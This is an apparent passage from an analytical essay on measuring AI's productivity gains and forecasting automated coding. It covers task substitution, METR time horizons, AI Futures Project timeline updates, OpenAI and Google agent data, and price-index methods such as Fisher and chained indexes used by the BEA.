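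With AI, she got two hours' worth of value from an hour she would otherwise have spent on her usual work, so she gained one hour. If AI didn't affect the other seven hours of her day, the whole day's work would have taken 17 hours by hand, 2.1 times as long as it did. But the day produced nine hours' worth of value, a gain of only 12.5%.

The gain depends on the most she would have spent on the tool:

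| The tool's worth to her | Would she build it without AI? | Hours gained with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | No | 1 |
| 6 hours | No | 5 |
| 15 hours | Yes | 9 |

If the tool is worth more than ten hours to her, she would have built it anyway, so AI saves her the full nine. If it is worth less, she gains its value minus the hour she spent building it with AI. Either way, she gains at most the nine hours counted in the time savings factor, so the factor is an upper bound on added value.

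Doing work with AI that would not have been done without it is *task substitution*. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure AI's effect on productivity, or *uplift*. The first two compare hours with and without AI for a fixed set of tasks:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

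Here *t*<sup>0</sup> and *t*<sup>1</sup> are the hours a task takes without and with AI. The quantities *x*<sup>0</sup> and *x*<sup>1</sup> are how many of each task a person chose to do before and after getting AI. Old tasks are those of a typical day before AI, and new tasks are those of a typical day with it. The remaining measure, *uplift in value*, is how much more value the person produces in the same time. Under certain conditions, uplift in value lies between the other two:

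$$U_{\text{old}} \leq U_{\text{value}} \leq U_{\text{new}}$$

METR gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. At first, each document or pull request takes an hour, so she completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she completes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises by 41%.

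In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The three measures are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. They diverge because a larger time saving gives the developer more reason to change what she does.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the inequality with an argument that economists use for price indices. Without AI, the engineer could produce the same value as she does now by doing the same tasks, which would take the hours in the numerator of uplift on new tasks. Those hours are the most she would need, because a different mix of tasks might produce the same value sooner. The lower bound follows from the same reasoning in reverse. With AI, she could repeat her old tasks in less time, and she may do better by changing them.

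The proof assumes that the developer chooses tasks to produce the most value and correctly judges how much AI helps with each. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value. METR warns that the inequality can fail in practice because people may misjudge where AI helps, as they did in the 2025 trial, or try a task to learn from it.

The bound can also fail when the person who chooses the task doesn't receive most of the benefit. If the developer's colleagues adopt her tool and it is worth 30 hours to the company, the company gains 29 hours, far more than the nine that the time savings factor implies. She still wouldn't have built it by hand, because it was worth only two hours to her.

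### How much work is new?

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the time saving suggests. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began making personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Such an app might once have taken him months, but he hadn't been making any, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. The time saving on this kind of work can overstate its value by any factor. If the developer's tool had needed 1,000 hours by hand, her time savings factor would be 1,000, but her gain would still be one hour.

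There is a little evidence on how common this is. Of the eight pull requests that METR's staff member estimated, three and a half would not have been done without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated unassisted time. Deng cites an internal Anthropic survey that put the share of such work at 27%. If a person's factor is 10 and 47% of the unassisted hours were for work of no value, excluding those hours while still counting all the time spent on AI lowers the factor to about 5.

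METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Task substitution would produce such a gap, but the answers are still beliefs, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more cautious.

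Data from companies suggest another reason why faster coding adds less value than the hours saved imply. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the amount of software the firms produced did not increase as much. With agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A time savings factor based on the author's hours leaves out this extra work. For example, if AI saves an author three hours on a change but adds an hour of review for a colleague, the team saves only two hours.

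MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly describes developers who write much more code with AI but whose software releases increase less.

Individual developers can speed up much more than overall progress does. In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had spent over two months examining the company's internal data, found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It called the polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the company. METR's own figure measures progress on easily checked tasks and may overstate the real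 improvement. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

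## Forecasts built on person-time

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon, counts the doublings between today's horizon and the target, and multiplies by the doubling time:

$$T = T_0 + D\log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

Here *H*<sub>0</sub> is the horizon measured on date *T*<sub>0</sub>, *H*\* is the target and *D* is the doubling time. An AI with a 2-hour horizon needs four doublings to reach 32 hours, which takes two years if the doubling time is six months.

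METR's 2025 paper used a target of one working month (167 hours). In his January 2026 post for METR, Kwa says the trend line reaches that target in 2030. He considers that date and the trend's slope the paper's most important numbers, ahead of any particular model's horizon.

The forecast date for a one-month horizon depends on where the calculation starts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025, which is 7.4 doublings short of a month. At 207 days per doubling, that gives spring 2029. Starting from o3, which had a 110-minute horizon two months later, gives the end of 2028. A line fitted to every model since 2019 gives a later date if the newest models lie above it.

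The forecast also depends on the required success rate. At 80%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was only 15 minutes, and the same doubling time from that starting point gives a date of mid-2030. In spring 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 timelines update* repeated the calculation at 80% with a doubling time of 125 days and got February 2029.

Forecasters usually want the date of an event, such as a company no longer needing programmers. No particular event happens when AIs can do month-long tasks, so someone has to decide which horizon the event requires.

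### Choosing the threshold

The April 2025 model from AI 2027 forecasts a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer. Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, the model's two main developers, disagreed about the 80% time horizon an AI would need on METR's scale to reach this level. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years.

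Starting from 15 minutes, Jurkovic's target is 10 doublings away and Lifland's is just over 16. At their central doubling time of 4.5 months, the two targets are 28 months apart. Lifland's 80% interval for his target ran from one month to 1,200 years, and the forecast dates for those two ends are more than five years apart.

Lifland's 10-year horizon includes a conversion between units. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the best people would take under strong incentives. He converted this to 10 years on METR's scale, which uses slower baseliners and tidier tasks. That factor of 20 accounts for 4.3 of the doublings, or about 19 months of calendar time.

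The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later adopted a milestone called the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's model uses METR's horizons to estimate how much *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) this milestone requires.

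In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his central estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one, and his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The table applies these changes one at a time with the simple formula, starting from an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026, roughly what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Target | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date |
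|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.6 | Late 2031 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 11.0 | Early 2031 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11.0 | Late 2029 |

The lower target brings the date forward by about nine months, and the faster doubling by another 16 months. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both of his dates are earlier than the table's because his model allows doublings to get faster over time.

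Kokotajlo lowered the target because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is reasonable, since a model that does more of an engineer's job than its horizon suggested is evidence that the whole job needs a shorter horizon. But it also means that the same model narrowed the gap twice, by raising the current horizon and by lowering the target. Nobody has measured the target independently, and no benchmark can measure horizons close to that length. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that horizons would stop being very meaningful beyond about one month at 80% success, and even Kokotajlo's reduced target is twelve times that.

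### The cost of a wrong unit

Suppose the human times on a benchmark are all too long by a factor *k*, compared with the worker the forecaster has in mind. An AI with a published horizon of *H*<sub>0</sub> then has a true horizon of *H*<sub>0</sub>/*k*, and the formula gives

$$T' = T_0 + D\log_2\left(\frac{kH^*}{H_0}\right) = T + D\log_2 k$$

If the human times are too long by a factor of *k*, the forecast date moves later by *D* log<sub>2</sub> *k*, where *D* is the doubling time. If they are too short by the same factor, the date moves earlier by the same amount. The target's length cancels out, so the shift is the same for a month-long task as for a year-long one.

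| Source of error | *k* | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric instead of arithmetic mean | 1.25 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Newcomer instead of maintainer, smallest gap | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Tenfold error | 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| Newcomer instead of maintainer, largest gap | 18 | 15 months | 28 months |

A tenfold error in person-time moves the forecast date by a year or two, though it would ruin a cost estimate. The date shifts less when the trend is faster, and not at all when the target contains the same error. For example, a forecaster who measures both the target and today's horizon in newcomers' hours can ignore how much faster a maintainer would be.

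An error that grows with task length is worse because it also changes the doubling time. Using stronger baseliners on the hardest tasks would have this effect. If METR's times are right at one hour but four times too long at 1,000 hours, a published rise from 1 hour to 1,000 is 8 doublings instead of 10, and a published doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.5. The error in any forecast based on the published doubling time then grows the further ahead it extends.

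Kwa argues that errors of this kind have little effect on METR's long-run trend because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Removing two of those doublings would lengthen the doubling time by less than a fifth. But recent trends cover a much smaller range. If horizons rise from 1 hour to 8 in a year, they double three times, or once every four months. If the 8-hour tasks really take only 4 hours, there are only two doublings, and the doubling time is six months.

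The formula also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. AI 2027's model gives substantial weight to the alternative that each one takes 10% less time than the last. Its developers reason that an AI able to work for one month may need to learn little more to work for two. If *n* doublings are needed and the first takes *D*, the total time is

$$D\,\frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

This never exceeds 10*D*, however large *n* gets. With *D* at 4.5 months, the AI reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. The table starts from 15 minutes in March 2025 and leaves out the model's smaller adjustments, such as four months to make the AI faster and cheaper.

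| Target on METR's scale | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Any length at all | Never | December 2028 |

If growth accelerates, Jurkovic's and Lifland's targets are under eight months apart instead of 28, and a unit error matters less the later it comes into play. After ten doublings, a tenfold error then adds about 5 months, compared with 15 if growth is steady. If each doubling takes 10% *more* time than the last, the same error adds 43 months.

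The assumption about acceleration can therefore affect a forecast more than everything else. Kwa points out that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

### Forecasts that use fewer hours

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was looking for a better measure than time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

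The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one means that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the level for an automated coder at 20:

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) \approx 21\text{ months}$$

which leads to May 2028. This method needs no opinion about how long a project takes, but it does need to know how long engineers would have taken without AI. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose average estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The unit-error formula applies here too. If the true uplift in August was 1.5 instead of 2, the date slips by one doubling, or five months.

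For Kokotajlo, forecasts based on horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. The group found this somewhat encouraging, though the same person had chosen the parameters for each. The overall median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

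The project's November update mainly concerns a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median had been around 2030. Since AI research includes a lot of coding, the update presumably implies an automated coder by 2027 as well.

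METR's investigation of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the investigation and other evidence in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
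|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

None of the simple extrapolations in the table counts doublings of task length, so errors in METR's human times affect the forecasts less. But the forecasts depend heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Thezvi thinks the update points in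 the right direction but still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors.

### Parity with the AI of 2020

Cotra's alternative does not use hours. By her test, AI reaches parity in a field when losing all the field's human workers would cost less than going back to the AI of 2020. Suppose a software company would lose $60 million a year without its engineers and $45 million a year if it had to return to 2020-era AI. AI has not reached parity there, because losing the engineers would cost more. If better models raised the cost of returning to 2020-era AI to $70 million a year, and the cost of losing the engineers stayed the same, AI would have reached parity.

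The automated coder is a similar test for one occupation, but it compares losing the engineers with giving up AI completely. The test therefore has to define what counts as AI, since programmers have used automatic code completion for decades. Fixing the baseline at 2020 settles this, because the company keeps that year's completion tools and loses the coding agents. It also stops the baseline from moving. If the test compared today's AI with last year's, a company could depend on AI for most of its work and still lose little by going back one version.

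The test does not specify a time period, and the company could pass it over a week but fail it over five years. In the first week without engineers, most of the company's software would keep running, whereas it would notice the loss of its coding agents immediately. Over several years, the company could hire more people to make up for weaker AI, but with no engineers at all, its products might slowly fail.

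It is also unclear what else goes back to 2020 along with the base year. The company presumably keeps libraries that AI has written since then. Its younger engineers may never have worked without an assistant, so part of the time lost by reverting would go to retraining them. Parity is also a comparison of totals, so the last few people could still be doing essential work after AI has passed parity.

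*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey in which 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation said what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing resources. Cotra's test would be met if they would give up roughly 100% of the headcount rather than go back to 2020-era AI. An answer of 40% does not mean they are two-fifths of the way there, because a team that can choose whom to lose will start with the people it would miss least. Repeating such surveys could show a trend, though three months is too short to hire replacements or reorganise.

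### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In November 2026 the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared horizon forecasts with data on work inside AI companies. He calculates that AIs succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmarks imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. He says the forecast in AI 2027's original scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

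The benchmark horizons in this comparison are themselves inferred. Naam estimates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, using the rule that every five points doubles the 80% horizon. If the index overstates a model's capability by five points, half of the gap disappears.

The company data come from two OpenAI posts, published on 6 September and 18 November, and a chart that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

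OpenAI's tasks are jobs its researchers gave to coding agents during their work. The September post sorted this work into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that high-level planning was still rare. OpenAI groups tasks by the hours it estimates a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

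The two posts also treat human help differently. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that more than half of the successes on 4-to-8-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the November figures as counting tasks that agents completed without intervention. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method between the posts, so the two series should not be joined.

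These definitions explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI can do some of these tasks under direction and still fail one in five 16-minute tasks when working alone.

### Two trends from the same data

OpenAI's November post gives March and October success rates for two ranges of task length. A rough check on Naam is to draw METR's logistic curve through each month's pair of rates, treating the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

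| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's estimate, partly by luck. He raised that estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

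Naam's more important claim is that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing. As he says, exponential growth soon makes up for even a hundredfold gap, which is only about seven doublings. A slower trend would be much more serious. The table supports his claim at 80% success. But at 50%, OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, which is not dramatically slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks.

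The 80% result is also fragile. It is far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data used here, so it depends on the slope of the curve. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October rather than 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes rather than 16. A worse result would have produced a longer horizon, the same oddity METR found when it altered Claude Opus 4.6's record.

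Failures unrelated to task length can also lower the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Kwa similarly points out that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, every model's 99% horizon will be zero.

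OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Suppose agents' success rate on one set of tasks rises from 50% to 80%. The researchers respond by also giving them an equal number of harder tasks, and the agents succeed on 20% of those. The overall success rate is still 50%, although the agents have become much better. Grouping tasks by length corrects for this only if the harder tasks are also longer.

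### Differences of unit and differences of capability

Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are only 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's suite, which seems hard to reconcile with Naam's figures. Writing in spring 2026, months before Naam, he also thought the gap didn't seem to be growing rapidly.

Part of the disagreement is about the success rate, since Greenblatt was mainly discussing 50% horizons and Naam uses 80%. That can't explain all of it. At 50%, the rough horizon for OpenAI's agents in March was 51 minutes, while METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 14 times as long. The two figures describe different companies' models, and METR thinks errors in its human completion times may inflate the 12 hours, but a factor of 2 or 3 still looks too small for tasks that agents must finish without help.

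The choice of human could account for much of the rest. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to 10 times faster than the generally skilled programmers behind METR's times, but concludes that this can't explain gaps as large as his. However, if OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the code, and one of METR's newcomers would need 10 times as long, the 16 minutes at OpenAI would be 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from a factor of 33 to 3.3. On the same assumption, Google's would fall from 41 to about 4. But a factor of 10 is at the high end, and METR measured its largest differences on jobs that took a maintainer only a few minutes. If newcomers take 3 times as long, OpenAI's gap is still 11.

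The remaining difference is mostly one of capability. In Redwood Research's spring post, Greenblatt says AIs have poor judgment in many domains, and that their judgment is improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He also thinks relatively little AI research consists of the easily checked software work that AIs do best. Although he gives very long horizons for that kind of work, he put just under a 30% chance on AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028.

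OpenAI's results also vary by kind of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write software for running models and serving them to users. Task length may explain some of the difference, since monitoring a training run could be a shorter job. But if the tasks are similar in length, no conversion between one worker's hours and another's would remove the difference.

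If the whole factor of 33 were a constant error in the unit, it would delay a forecast date by 18 months, assuming capability doubles every 3.6 months. If agents improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay keeps growing. At the rates in the table above, OpenAI's agents would reach tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) in mid-2029 at 50% success and in about 2041 at 80%.

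## How to put estimates from different eras on one scale

Naam found a gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's own work, but its size depends on whose hours the estimator counts. Most comparisons of person-time depend on several such choices. The table lists the assumptions behind the main figures so far.

| Figure | Deliverable | Human assumed | Context | Permitted tools | Basis | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
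| Red Hat Linux 7.1: 8,000 person-years | 30 million lines | Staff of 1970s projects | New project | Those of the 1970s, no reused code | Modelled from size | Replacement effort |
| FORTRAN compiler: 18 person-years | Compiler with fast output | IBM's team | Designed it themselves | Those of 1954–57 | Recorded | Historical effort |
| Claude's C compiler: a few person-years | Compiler that builds Linux | Compiler expert | Knows GCC and LLVM | GCC for checking, no AI | Rough guess | Replacement effort |
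| METR's older tasks: seconds to 30 hours | Result that passes a scoring program | Paid professional | New to the task | Mostly no AI | Measured, with expert values for 29% | Unassisted time |
| METR's November 2026 tasks: far longer | Some open-ended work | Skilled professional | Learns the project along the way | Presumably no AI | Longest times estimated | Unassisted time |
| Gotree: 2 to 17 weeks | Identical output | Software engineer | Has the manual, not the source | Original program, no AI | Estimated | Replacement effort |
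| METR staff's coding sessions: factors of 1.5 to 13 | Successful output of each session | Experienced engineer | Knows the codebase | No AI | Estimated by an AI model | Time saved |
| OpenAI's research tasks: 2 to 8 hours | Jobs that researchers gave to agents | Probably an OpenAI researcher | Probably knows the code | Presumably no AI | Estimated | Unassisted time |

Only the FORTRAN figure records how much time people spent on the original program. Dividing its 18 person-years by the few person-years an expert might need to write Claude's C compiler wouldn't measure a productivity gain, because the two rows differ in every column.

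Even benchmarks that use the same method can base their human times on different people. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a set of machine-learning tasks, uses a language model to estimate how long the tasks would take a median AI researcher working without AI. METR's contractors, by contrast, could use AI on the RE-Bench tasks.

### A procedure

To compare two figures, an estimator has to restate both in the same terms:

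1. Fix the deliverable and its quality, including the tests it must pass and whether other people have to maintain the code.
2. Fix the worker's skill and what they already know about the program.
3. Fix the base year, the libraries the worker may use, and whether AI is among the tools.
4. Choose solo time or team time. For team time, give the number of people.
5. Count only hands-on hours, and state how many make a month.
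6. Estimate the effort by two methods that don't depend on the same main input.
7. Give a range.

Estimators often skip the quality part of step 1. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR itself lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. For instance, few penalise a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. A payroll system in which one mistake could pay everyone twice is a different deliverable from one that only has to pass its tests, even if the two have identical features.

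The invoice program shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the target is one competent developer, new to the code, who works alone with 2026 libraries and no AI. One method starts from the 3,000 hours the original took. If 500 of them went into features the wholesaler later dropped, 2,500 remain. Libraries now do 60% of that work, leaving 1,000 hours, and better tools save a quarter of those, leaving 750.

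The other method is to time a sample. A developer builds 3 of the program's 24 screens in 54 hours, so at that rate all 24 would take 432. She allows another 48 for the database and final testing, which makes 480 hours. She can't be the developer who rebuilt the program with the assistant, because that developer now knows it too well.

The geometric mean of the two estimates, 750 and 480 hours, is 600 hours. If each method is usually right to within a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, the mean is usually right to within a factor of about 1.6. That gives a range of 370 to 980 hours. The rebuild with AI took 100 hours, so the time savings factor is between 3.7 and 9.8. Dividing 3,000 by 100 gives a factor of 30, which is far outside this range.

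Using two methods helps only if they can give different answers. COCOMO and QSM's typical rates both start from a line count, so needless code would inflate both estimates. When two estimates are very far apart, the methods are usually estimating different jobs. For gotree, COCOMO's figure is at least ten times Epoch AI's, but the two shouldn't be averaged because one describes an original project and the other a rebuild.

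### Why there is no factor for "productivity since 1990"

Tools help some products far more than others, so the number by which to divide 1990 figures depends on which products people build, although using one number for all of them would be much less work. In an invented example, a software company makes product A, which takes 10 person-months with old tools and 1 with new ones, and product B, which takes 200 with old tools and 4 with new ones.

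| | Old tools | New tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One B | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| 10 A and 1 B | 300 | 14 | 21 |
| 10 A and 20 B | 4,100 | 90 | 46 |

With the old tools, B cost twenty times as much as A, so customers ordered ten of A and only one of B. With the new tools, B costs four times as much as A, and customers order twenty of B and still ten of A. The company can truthfully report a 21-fold gain on its old output or a 46-fold gain on its new output.

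Economists have the same difficulty with prices. A *Laspeyres* index uses the quantities people bought in the earlier period, and a *Paasche* index uses those of the later period. The *Fisher* index is the geometric mean of the two. Written as gains in labour productivity, with *h* for the hours per product and *q* for the number of each product, they are

$$G_L = \frac{\sum h_0 q_0}{\sum h_1 q_0}, \qquad G_P = \frac{\sum h_0 q_1}{\sum h_1 q_1}, \qquad G_F = \sqrt{G_L \times G_P}$$

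where 0 stands for the old tools and 1 for the new ones. Here the Laspeyres gain is 21, the Paasche gain is 46 and the Fisher gain is 31. Official indexes track prices rather than gains, so they would show the reciprocals. By the Fisher measure, the labour for a typical bundle has fallen to 3.2% of what it was.

METR's uplift on old tasks is a Laspeyres measure, and its uplift on new tasks is a Paasche measure. In both of METR's worked examples of task substitution, the Fisher measure equals the gain in value, which is 41% in one and 124% in the other. The match depends on the simple formula for value in those examples, but it shows why the Fisher measure is a reasonable choice when nobody knows how much people value each product.

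The Fisher gain of 31 still doesn't describe A or B. If we use it to convert an old estimate for A, we get a third of a month with new tools, but A takes a whole month. Converting an estimate for a single program requires the gain for similar programs. An average is only useful for a large mixture, such as a country's software output.

Time horizons also depend on the mixture of tasks. In his January 2026 post for METR, Kwa reports that the same method gives fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. A single horizon for "computer work" would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contained.

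### Chaining, and products that are new

The Laspeyres and Paasche gains are far apart partly because so much changed between the two periods. *Chaining* divides a long interval into shorter ones, calculates a gain for each and multiplies the results. Suppose the company also has records from halfway through:

| | Months for A | Months for B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 10 | 200 | 10 A, 1 B |
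| Intermediate tools | 4 | 40 | 10 A, 5 B |
| New tools | 1 | 4 | 10 A, 20 B |

From old to intermediate tools, the Laspeyres gain is 3.75 and the Paasche gain is 4.6. From intermediate to new, they are 8 and 9.3. Multiplying the links gives chained gains of 30 for Laspeyres and 43 for Paasche, which are much closer together than 21 and 46. The chained Fisher gain is 36.

The chained answer differs from the direct one, 31, because it accounts for what the company was building in between. It is usually the better answer over several decades, since a 1990 bundle of programs has little in common with what anyone builds in 2026, but it also accumulates errors. If 40 years are split into eight links, each uncertain by a factor of 1.3, the whole chain is uncertain by a factor of about 2.1 if the errors are independent and 8.2 if they all go the same way.

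Chaining also requires data that hardly anyone has collected. Each link needs the hours it took to build the same products with two consecutive generations of tools, but most companies build a program once and never learn how long it would have taken with the previous generation.

Some products couldn't have been built with the old tools. No number of programmers could have made a 1990 mobile phone transcribe speech, because the phone didn't have the computing power. If the new bundle includes such a product, the labour needed to build it with the old tools is infinite, and so is the Paasche gain. A Laspeyres index leaves the product out.

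One remedy is to leave the product out of the chain until it exists in two neighbouring periods. This captures later improvements but misses the gain from having the product at all. The other is to replace the infinite labour with the most labour customers would have paid for. Suppose the company's new output also includes one product C, which takes 3 months. If customers would have paid for at most 300 months of work on it, the Paasche gain rises only from 46 to 47. If an estimator instead guesses that C would have taken 10,000 months, that one guess raises the gain to 152.

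### How statistical agencies price software

National statistical agencies have worked on a related problem for decades. To measure yearly growth in the amount of software that companies buy, they have to separate changes in price from changes in quantity and quality. *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021) describes how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, does this. In January 1996 BEA replaced its main fixed-basket Laspeyres measure with a chained Fisher index, because a fixed basket doesn't account for buyers switching to goods that get cheaper.

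For some goods, BEA corrects for quality with a *hedonic* index. An economist collects the prices and characteristics of many computer models and estimates how much each characteristic adds to the price. Suppose this year's $1,000 computer is faster than last year's $1,000 computer, and the estimates imply that one this fast would have cost $1,300 last year. The quality-adjusted price has then fallen by 23%, although both computers sold for $1,000.

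Packaged software sells on a market, so BEA can follow its price. Custom software prices are harder to follow because each customer buys something different, and software that companies write for their own use has no price. BEA originally priced both from the cost of the inputs, mainly programmers' pay. If pay and other costs rose by 4%, the index rose by 4%, even if programmers had become twice as productive. In 2003 BEA began giving a 25% weight to the price of packaged software, which does reflect productivity.

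In 2018 BEA added an explicit productivity adjustment to the input costs, backdated to 1997. It averages about 1.5 percentage points a year for 1997–2006 and 0.8 points from 2007, which compounds to a productivity gain of about 27% by 2017. BEA based the adjustment partly on productivity in the whole private economy outside farming, and Strassner and Wasshausen call it imprecise and conservative.

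BEA had hoped to do better by using function points. It had the prices, hours and functional sizes of more than 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013. In preliminary work, the price of custom software fell by 10% to 25% a year, depending on the method, while the published index rose by about 1% a year. At those rates, over seven years the price would fall by 52% to 87%, while the index would rise by 7%. But BEA tested dozens of models and found the results too volatile to use. The price per function point also varied so much between projects that function points didn't seem to be a uniform unit.

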